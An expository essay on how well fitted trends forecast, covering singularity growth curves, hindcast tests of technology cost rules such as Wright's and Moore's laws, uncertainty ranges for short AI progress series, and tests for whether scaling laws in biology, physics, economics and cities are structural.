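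Ben Garfinkel questioned the pattern in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Many of the early population figures in these datasets are little better than guesses. Early output figures are even weaker, because most are a guessed population multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. A smooth curve through such numbers may partly reflect the assumptions of the people who estimated them.

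Garfinkel's other objection is that a few separate periods of roughly steady growth, each faster than the last, can look like one smooth acceleration, even if the data are accurate. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had described history as a series of such periods, with the economy doubling about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. If growth followed a single hyperbolic law, it should also have sped up steadily within the farming era, but Garfinkel found little reliable evidence that it did. The choice of model affects forecasts because a hyperbola has an end date, while a series of steady periods doesn't predict when the next jump will come.

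Yakovenko's fits partly support Garfinkel. The hyperbola that runs to 2030 describes population only from about 1700, when the number of people added each year became roughly four times what the older trend implied. Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But growth also sped up before 1700, so a few exponentials don't describe the data well either. The acceleration of the last three centuries is well documented, but the claim that one equation covers the last ten thousand years isn't well supported.

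The best evidence that more people produce more inventions comes from comparing places, which doesn't require fitting an end date. If the idea is right, large populations should advance faster than small ones. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out in 1993 that rising seas separated several populations at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the most advanced technology was in Eurasia and Africa, the largest connected region, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Geography set the sizes of these regions, so they could not be adjusted to fit the theory. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and four cases are far too few to estimate an exponent.

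The mechanism is a loop in which people produce ideas, ideas produce wealth, and wealth supports more people. The last step failed in the 1960s, when birth rates fell as countries grew richer. Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) argues that this cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers without more births. This new step would have its own speed and its own limits, such as chip supply and the time experiments take, and an end date fitted to centuries of human births can't predict either.

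## How well fitted trends have predicted

The doomsday and singularity curves failed as forecasts, but less ambitious trend lines have predicted fairly well. For many products, a forecaster could have extended the past cost trend ten or twenty years with moderate success, without knowing why costs were falling. Researchers have measured the size of the errors these forecasts would have made, so a forecaster can give a margin of error even for a trend that nobody can explain.

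### Testing a rule on the past

In a hindcast, a researcher fits a rule to the data up to a past year, forecasts the later years and compares the forecasts with the real figures. Suppose a product cost $100 in 1980 and $60 in 1985. If the cost keeps falling at that rate, it reaches $36 in 1990 and $21.60 in 1995. If the real cost in 1995 was $30, the error is ln(30/21.60), or 0.33. On this logarithmic scale, a forecast of twice the real cost is as large an error as a forecast of half the real cost.

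Hindcasting is a stricter test than a good fit, because a rule with many adjustable numbers can match the past closely and still forecast badly, but one hindcast proves little. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. The later counts, up to 2018, all fell within the predicted range, but four years is a short test for a trend that had already lasted 44 years.

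### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six rules for predicting unit cost. They tested the rules on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

| What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|
| Cumulative production (Wright's law) | Best overall |
| Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
| Date (generalised Moore's law) | Slightly worse, mainly at long horizons |
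| Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Cumulative production and date | Good fits, but large and erratic forecast errors |

Wright's and Moore's rules predicted almost equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument requires. The rules based on production also had an advantage, because the hindcasts used the real production figures for later years, which a forecaster would have had to predict.

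Adding a second input made the forecasts worse. With short series, the extra parameter mostly fits noise in the past data. The rule in the last row, which Nordhaus had proposed, forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as the choice among the remaining rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Their costs changed slowly, so any sensible forecast would have been close, and such products account for part of the good record.

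For the typical technology, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. At that rate, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.17 at the start would be off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years.

### Why the error grows

The usual way to fit a trend is to draw a line through the middle of the data and treat departures from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead start each forecast from the latest cost and treat every surprise as permanent. Their model is a random walk with drift:

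ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If a shortage makes solar panels 20 per cent more expensive than expected, the fitted line predicts that the price will return to its old path, while the random walk predicts that it will fall at the usual rate from its higher level.

The size of the forecast error follows in four steps:

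1. Over the next τ years, τ new shocks add up. If they are independent, their total has a variance of τ·K².
2. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past yearly changes. The estimate has a variance of K²/m.
3. Any mistake in the drift repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large. Its variance is then τ²·K²/m.
4. The total variance is K²·(τ + τ²/m).

When the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast error. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from the drift. The table uses K = 0.15, the value for solar panels. The 95 per cent range runs from the central forecast divided by the number shown to the central forecast multiplied by it.

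| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 33 past changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 19 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

With only five past changes the true range is wider still, because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few numbers.

The formula also implies that extending a trend beats a forecast of no change, on average, only if the real drift is larger in magnitude than K/√m, whatever the horizon. A forecast of no change avoids the error in the estimated drift but misses the real drift. For primary aluminium, the drift is about −0.02 and K is 0.08, so a forecaster needs more than 16 past changes for the trend to do better, compared with three for solar panels.

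Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the next year. This changes the variance to:

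K²·[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)]/(1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the forecast errors at nearly every horizon. That value was chosen to fit the errors, so the agreement in overall size is not an independent test. The agreement across 20 horizons is better evidence, because adjusting a single number could easily have failed to produce it. Costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, but few of the series are long enough to check this.

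#### A forecast for solar panels

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 past yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and K = 0.15. Their forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, works out as follows:

1. The central forecast is 0.82·e^(−0.10·17), or about $0.15.
2. The simple formula gives τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33 = 25.8. The standard deviation is 0.15·√25.8, or 0.76.
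3. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises the standard deviation to 1.03.
4. The 95 per cent range therefore extends by a factor of e^(1.96·1.03), or about 7.6, in each direction. It runs from 2 cents to $1.13.

A straight line would have given only the 15-cent forecast, without a range. The range includes prices above the starting price, and the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 per cent. Without the carry-over, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

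The 15 cents is the median of the possible prices. The mean is about 26 cents, because prices can end up much further above the median than below it. Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, found this effect in an earlier test of experience curves, where the forecasts had little bias on a logarithmic scale but overstated the savings in money. A government planning a budget should therefore use the mean.

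### Forecasts that depend on production

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, using 51 of the technologies. In their model, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is proportional to the growth of cumulative production, plus a shock. If production has grown at a steady rate r and will grow at a rate f, the variance of the forecast error is:

σ²·(τ + (τ²/m)·(f/r)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. Doubling the growth rate quadruples the part of the variance due to uncertainty in the exponent, because the forecast moves further beyond past production. The table applies this to solar panels over ten years, with the study's estimates: an exponent of −0.38, σ = 0.145, 40 past changes and a small carry-over of shocks.

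| Growth of cumulative production | Central forecast (cost now = 100) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 37% a year, as in the past | 30 | 9 to 97 |
| 89% a year, twice the continuous rate | 9 | 2 to 39 |

The ranges overlap a lot, so even if a programme succeeded in speeding up production, costs might not be visibly lower than under business as usual. The second row also assumes that production causes the fall in cost, an assumption the hindcasts do not test.

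Alberth found that Wright's law forecast far better than the time trend. Lafond and colleagues found it only slightly better, although they also gave it the real production figures.

### Solar costs and the expert models

The strongest evidence for simple extrapolation comes from solar power, where it predicted costs much better than elaborate models did. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined integrated assessment models, which combine energy, the economy and the climate and help guide climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

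| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| Long-run trend in solar costs | About 10% | 65% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

The trend also gave too high a cost for 2020, but it was much closer than any of the projections. Modellers call their results projections to signal that they are not forecasts, but a planner who needed a cost for 2020 would still have done better by extrapolating the trend.

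Many of these models already contain Wright's law. Modelers add limits on how fast a technology can spread and floors on its cost, because otherwise the model may project implausibly fast growth in solar power. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports them. The comparison therefore shows that a plain trend beat a trend with guessed limits, but leaves open whether it would beat a well-understood mechanism.

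Knowing a physical limit can improve a forecast based on a fitted trend, as American coal power shows. McNerney and colleagues report that the first coal plants turned less than 3 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity. The average rose more than tenfold in 80 years and then stayed at 32 to 34 per cent for half a century. An exponential curve drawn through 3 per cent in 1882 and 32 per cent in 1960 would pass 100 per cent in the late 1990s. Thermodynamics limits the steam cycles in typical plants to around 46 per cent even before other losses, so engineers had good reason to expect the rise to stop.

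Trend fits have also forecast costs more accurately than individual experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked both kinds of forecast against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend models came closer, and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. Experts generally gave narrower ranges in their forecasts for 2030, which suggests overconfidence. Nearly all forecasts from both methods underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the team's caution that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. The six technologies all did well in the same decade, so they should not be counted as six independent tests.

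Way and colleagues also tested Wright's law with hindcasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 per cent ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wide because the record was short and erratic. Even for solar, which has a long record, the range for 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour if the world moves quickly to clean energy.

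### How the data flatter extrapolation

A forecaster who tests trends only on technologies that kept improving will conclude that trends continue. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. The 13 included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 per cent a year. The selection used each complete series, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict, so someone making a real forecast could not have known which technologies to leave out.

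The original 66 were not a random sample either. Most came from published studies of falling costs, and people rarely publish an experience curve for a product that failed. Farmer and Lafond class nearly three quarters of the remaining 53 as chemicals. Many of those series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, a year before the oil shock raised the cost of making many chemicals. Lafond and colleagues warn that their similar data probably have a "strong sample bias".

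Farmer and Lafond reply that they set out to forecast only technologies that are improving, and make no claim about the rest. They accept that trends sometimes break, but their data include several breaks, which already count towards the measured errors. They also removed a random half of the technologies, 10,000 times, and the errors grew in the same way. Finally, poor data should make forecasting harder, so cleaner data would probably improve the results.

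The answer about breaks is persuasive for the kinds of break in the data. Removing technologies at random doesn't address the main objection, which is selection, because every random half comes from the same list of successes. Way and colleagues deal with selection more directly. They say the vast majority of technologies do not improve much in cost, and they use a different model for fossil fuels, whose prices have no long-term trend. But the forecaster still has to decide which group a technology belongs to, and a long record is not enough to decide this, as the late reversal in the cost of building American coal plants shows.

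The measured error ranges are therefore best read as applying only to technologies that keep improving. A cautious forecaster should also allow for some chance that a technology will stop improving.

### What this supports for short AI series

Frequent releases of new AI models do not make up for the short history of measures such as time horizons. In a random walk, the best estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last points and the time between them. Thirty models released over three years therefore give no better an estimate of the yearly trend than four annual measurements would.

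A short record can still justify a forecast of further progress if the trend is steep. Suppose a measure has doubled every year for three years, so that μ = 0.69, and its shocks are as large as those in the cost of hard disks (K = 0.32). The drift is far above K/√m, which is 0.18, so extending the trend beats a forecast of no change. The size of the improvement is much less certain:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
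|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 to 4.1 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.7 to 37 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 4.5 to 920 times |

These ranges leave out the carry-over of shocks and the uncertainty in K, so they are too narrow if AI progress resembles the costs in the database. An AI series with smaller shocks would have narrower ranges, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks.

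A short record also makes it hard to tell which form the rule should take. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ greatly, depending on whether experience with one type of device, or in one region, lowers costs elsewhere. Someone forecasting AI faces a similar choice between one trend for the whole industry and a separate trend for each company.

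When data are scarce, forecasters can ask experts about a technology's features instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much customisation it needs. The researchers then apply the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of actual costs. AI has no comparable set of older technologies whose capabilities researchers have measured on the same scale.

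The largest difference may be in what is measured. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product every year, so its cost is relatively easy to track. Farmer and Lafond cite television sets as a harder case, because their quality improved while the unit remained "one television". AI benchmarks are harder still, because researchers replace the tasks once models have mastered them. An accurate forecast of the score can therefore be wrong about what the models can do.

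## Tests that a claim of structural law should pass

Neither a good forecasting record nor a good fit shows whether a trend is a structural law. A trend can forecast well for decades without being one, and the procedure of Clauset and colleagues can show which curve suits the data best, but not why the data follow it. Seven further tests bear on that question.

| Test | Explanation that a pass makes less likely |
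|---|---|
| A derivation gives the exponent | Someone only fitted the number |
| Independent methods give the same exponent | One method or data set produced it |
| Different systems collapse onto one curve | Their slopes are similar by chance |
| The law comes with a condition under which it will fail | Its defenders can excuse any failure afterwards |
| The relation survives a deliberate change in the input | Both quantities follow time or some third cause |
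| A prediction separates the mechanism from its rivals | Another mechanism explains the line equally well |
| A rule fixed in advance selects the data | The choice of points made the line |

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* in 2012 that a claimed power law should have statistical support, a mechanism, and a roughly straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. They pointed out that some power laws need no special explanation, because sums of many independent heavy-tailed quantities tend towards a power law, much as other sums tend towards a bell curve. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their statement that the "overwhelming majority" of the reported power laws examined had failed statistical testing. This is harsher than the evidence they cited, because 17 of the 24 data sets in Clauset's study passed the first test, though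 only one was rated "good".

### A derivation that gives the exponent

An exponent is more convincing if someone can calculate it without using the fitted line, as Dennard and colleagues did for transistors. The best-known attempt to do this in biology concerns metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at rest. In 1932 Max Kleiber published data on 13 mammals in which metabolic rate grows roughly as body mass to the power 0.74, and biologists later settled on 3/4. Simple geometry suggests 2/3, because a resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface. A 3-tonne elephant's metabolic rate should be about 2,200 times that of a 30-gram mouse if the exponent is 2/3, and about 5,600 times if it is 3/4.

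In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived 3/4 from the network of blood vessels. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, restate the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Each vessel splits into n smaller ones, down to capillaries that have the same size in every species.
2. The network fills the body, which makes each branch n^(−1/3) times as long as its parent.
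3. The branches together have the same cross-section as their parent, so each has n^(−1/2) times its radius.
4. The volume of a single vessel therefore shrinks by a factor of n^(4/3) at each split. An animal with N capillaries has a volume of blood proportional to N^(4/3), most of it in the larger vessels.
5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass M, and metabolic rate is proportional to N. Metabolic rate therefore grows as M^(3/4).

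West and colleagues argued that the third step follows from evolution minimising the energy lost in pumping blood. Dodds and colleagues found that the mathematics does not support this. If blood flows steadily, the minimisation leads to a metabolic exponent of 1. If it flows in pulses, the equations imply vessel walls of negative thickness, and a reasonable correction gives an exponent of 6/7. Assuming the third step directly still gives 3/4, and there is good evidence that blood vessels branch in a regular, self-similar way. The last step is also doubtful, because a resting animal does not use all its capillaries at once.

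This test can mislead when the theorist already knows the answer, because they can keep changing the assumptions until they get the right number. Other theories also give 3/4, including one that applies the surface argument to a four-dimensional body, so the number alone supports none of them.

Dodds and colleagues also tested both exponents against the data and rejected an exponent if its p-value was below 0.01.

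| Data | Species | Fitted exponent | p for 2/3 | p for 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals up to 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 | 0.91 | Below 10^−15 |
| Mammals over 10 kg | 34 | 0.877 | Below 10^−12 | Below 10^−7 |
| All mammals | 391 | 0.710 | Below 10^−6 | Below 10^−5 |
| Birds | 398 | 0.664 | 0.69 | Below 10^−15 |
| Kleiber's mammals | 13 | 0.738 | Below 10^−6 | 0.11 |

In the large data set, no single exponent fits all mammals. Dodds and colleagues do not propose a 2/3 law as a replacement, and they caution that 34 large species are too few to establish what happens above 10 kilograms. Stumpf and Porter nevertheless singled out metabolic scaling as a good power law because it has a theory behind it and data from bacteria to whales. Data over such a wide range leave little doubt that metabolism grows more slowly than mass, but they do not settle whether the exponent is 2/3 or 3/4, which is what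 the theories disagree about.

### Agreement between independent estimates

Agreement between studies is evidence for a law only if each estimate could have come out differently. Several studies that seemed to confirm the 3/4 law were not independent. In Samuel Brody's influential 1945 list of 67 mammals, 32 of the values were not raw measurements, and Brody had calculated most of those from earlier formulas. In 1960 Axel Hemmingsen drew a line with a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had already reported that slope, instead of fitting a line to his data.

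Physicists who study critical points have met this standard. If you heat a liquid under enough pressure, it reaches a critical point where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Close to that temperature, T_c, molecules fluctuate together over a distance that grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν). Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, compares four ways of finding the exponent ν:

| Method | ν | Margin of error |
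|---|---|---|
| Experiments on fluids and magnets | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Renormalization group | 0.6292 | 0.0005 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 0.63002 | 0.00010 |
| Conformal bootstrap | 0.62997097 | 0.00000012 |

The renormalization group is a method for calculating how the description of a system changes at larger and larger scales. The simulations use the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Stanley (1999) explains in *Scaling, universality, and renormalization* that this model applies to some magnets and to fluids at the critical point. The conformal bootstrap works out which exponents are compatible with the system's symmetries, without using a grid. These methods have different weaknesses, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain why they agree.

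Such precise methods disagree about liquid helium. An experiment on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1992 measured ν as 0.6709 ± 0.0001 for the transition at which helium begins to flow without friction. Simulations give a value eight standard errors away, and *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) reports that the bootstrap agrees with the simulations. *The λ-point anomaly in view of the seven-loop Hypergeometric resummation* (2020) obtained 0.6711 ± 0.0007 from the renormalization group, which is compatible with the experiment but too imprecise to rule out the simulations. Rychkov calls for further experiments. The disputed values differ by about 0.1 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for 2/3 and 3/4.

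### Collapse onto one curve, and a stated limit

Two systems can have similar slopes by accident, but whole curves are much less likely to match. To check for a match, a researcher rescales each system's axes as the theory prescribes and sees whether the data fall on a single curve. Physics Today (1977) shows that they do for five fluids, including helium and xenon, with exponents close to those of the Ising model. A xenon atom is about 33 times as heavy as a helium atom, so the shared curve can't depend on the details of either substance.

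Sethna (2022), in *Power laws in physics*, describes the procedure for avalanches, such as the bursts in which small regions of a magnet flip. In a sample of width L, the share of the motion in avalanches of size S follows this formula:

share = S^(1−τ) · F(S/L^d)

Here τ and d are exponents, and F is a curve that should be the same for every sample. The researcher multiplies the measured share by S^(τ−1), plots it against S/L^d, and adjusts τ and d until the curves for samples of different widths coincide.

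The formula also gives a limit to the power law. An avalanche cannot outgrow its sample, so the straight line must bend near S = L^d, and the bend must move predictably with a larger sample. Dennard scaling has a similar limit in the voltage, which anyone can check separately. "Other things being equal" is not such a limit, because a defender can find something that was unequal after any failure.

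The slope of a plot can mislead even when the collapse is good. Sethna's group simulated avalanches in a disordered magnet and obtained excellent collapses, but the straight part of the original plot had a different slope from the one the collapse implied. The visible slope was wrong because the curve F changed almost like a power of S over the range they could simulate. They needed a simulation with a billion sites to discover this, and the correct slope appears only with more than four orders of magnitude of data, so the two orders that Stumpf and Porter ask for would not have been enough.

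### Changing the input on purpose

Economists usually have to work with historical data because they can't set the conditions they study. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) used a car to show why a relation found in such data may not last. Tests on a flat, dry road could establish an accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. A driver could rely on it, but it would reveal nothing about how the engine works, and it could fail as soon as any part of the car changed, even though the laws of friction would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Nobody can determine how autonomous a relation is by inspecting its equation.

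In one of Haavelmo's examples, the fitted line even points the wrong way:

- Prices rise when banks lend more than people save.
- A higher interest rate reduces this excess lending.
- As long as there is excess lending, the banks keep raising their rate.

When central banks habitually raise interest rates in response to rising prices, rates and prices rise together. Raising rates holds prices down, but a line fitted to the data makes it look as if it pushes them up. The fitted relationship exists only because of the banks' habit and would no longer hold if they adopted another policy.

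In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, added that people adjust their behaviour when they learn of a new policy. Governments had been using a fitted relation in which higher inflation went with higher output. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of a product rise has to guess whether demand for that product has grown or whether all prices are rising. The seller treats this fraction of an unexpected rise as a real gain:

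θ = r²/(r² + g²)

Here r² is the variance of the product's price relative to other prices, and g² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If policy then becomes more erratic and g² quadruples, θ drops to one fifth, and the fitted relation becomes much flatter. Steady inflation has no effect on output once sellers expect it, so a government that followed the old line would get the inflation without the extra output.

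The best way to apply this test is to change the input and leave everything else as it was, as researchers do in a scaling ladder. Wartime orders came close to this for Wright's law. But passing the test supports a law only for the kind of change that someone tried. Neural scaling laws hold when a researcher adds compute under a fixed recipe, but this does not show that loss would keep its meaning under a legal limit. Kaplan's warning that developers would train their models differently under such a limit is an example of the Lucas critique.

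### Cities: rival explanations and the choice of data

Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and their colleagues proposed that cities obey scaling laws like those in biology. Bettencourt and West concluded that "size is the major determinant of most characteristics of a city". *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review, divides these characteristics into three groups. Income and other results of social contact grow faster than population, infrastructure grows more slowly, and individual needs such as housing grow in proportion. For the economic output of American cities, the exponent is about 1.12, so a city with twice the population has, on average, about 9 per cent more output per person.

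*Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) reanalysed 366 American metropolitan areas and obtained the same exponent for total output against population, with an R-squared of 0.96. But total output is population multiplied by output per person, so most of this fit comes from plotting population against itself. R-squared would still be 0.94 if output per person were unrelated to city size. For output per person, the power law has an R-squared of only 0.24. It predicts a typical city's figure to within 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for predicting the same figure for every city.

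Other curves fit just as well. Shalizi generated artificial cities from a logistic curve, on which output per person levels off in the largest cities, and fitted a power law to them. The exponent was again 1.12 and R-squared again 0.96.

To choose between mechanisms, a researcher has to measure something for which they imply different results. An older theory in economic geography holds that highly specialised services, such as finance, gather in large cities because they need many customers. If that explains the higher output per person in large cities, size should not help predict it once a city's mix of industries is known. Shalizi tested this in the 133 cities with complete data on four such industries. With those industries accounted for, the exponent relating output per person to city size was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028, so size no longer helped predict output per person.

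Bettencourt and colleagues argue in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) that larger cities have these industries because they are larger, so explaining output by industry is redundant. If they are right, Shalizi's calculation removed part of the effect it was meant to measure. They also report that the exponents stay roughly constant over time, which is some evidence for the law. Data from a single year can't settle whether they are right, but it would help to know what happens to output per person when a city grows for reasons unrelated to its economy.

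The definition of a city also matters. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, grouped the 8,850 wards of England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways. They varied the minimum population density, the minimum size of a city and the share of residents who had to commute to it. Most quantities, including total income, grew in proportion to population whichever definition they used.

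By contrast, the number of patents grew faster than population among cities with more than 10,000 people, but was consistent with simple proportionality among cities with more than 50,000. Researchers commonly use both cutoffs, so someone who wanted a scaling law could have picked the lower one without appearing to cheat. Some cities with more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, so they cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

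Fixing the selection rule before looking at the results prevents this kind of choice, but the rule can still be bad. The standard European definition includes only 21 cities in England and Wales and leaves out Oxford and Reading. When no rule is clearly right, it is safer to try all the reasonable ones and report the spread of results, as Arcaute and colleagues did. Trying other end points would also have shown how much OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months depended on AlphaGo Zero.

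The evidence against urban scaling also has limits. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London's unusual role may distort the results for the whole country, and Shalizi lacked ready access to the data on patents, crime, infrastructure and resource use. *Urban Scaling Laws* still treats it as an open question whether these laws are universal and their exponents stable.

### When a fitted formula is enough

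Anyone who insisted on a mechanism from the start would have thrown away some of the best formulas in science. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that a planet's orbital period grows as its distance from the Sun to the power 3/2. Kepler had six planets, whose distances span a factor of only 25, so the rule would have failed Stumpf and Porter's requirement on range. Isaac Newton explained it 68 years later. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light:

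wavelength = 364.56 nanometres · n²/(n² − 4)

For n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, Balmer's formula gives the four hydrogen lines that he started from. Niels Bohr derived it in 1913 and calculated its constant from the charge and mass of the electron and other known quantities.

Altmann describes a long-standing hope that statistical laws will serve, as Kepler's laws did, as a step from observations to a general theory. He considers the comparison simplistic because statistical laws are a different kind of regularity, and he sees no sign of a Newtonian theory of society.

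We also remember Kepler and Balmer because their formulas survived. Eighteenth-century astronomers had another formula, the Titius–Bode law, which put the planets' distances from the Sun at 0.4 + 0.3·2^k, taking the Earth's distance as 1. It gave 19.6 for Uranus, discovered in 1781 at 19.2, and 2.8 for Ceres, discovered in 1801 at 2.77. In 1801 its record of predictions would have looked excellent, but astronomers later found Neptune at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8. A fitted formula is therefore a good reason to look for a mechanism, but it does not replace one.

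Many forecasters don't need a mechanism. Lucas accepted that economic models forecast the next few quarters well, because forecasters keep adjusting the constants as errors appear. He wrote that his critique only occasionally matters for such forecasts. A company can extend the trend to estimate what solar panels will cost in three years, but a government that wants to know how much a subsidy would lower the cost needs a relation that still holds once the subsidy is in place.
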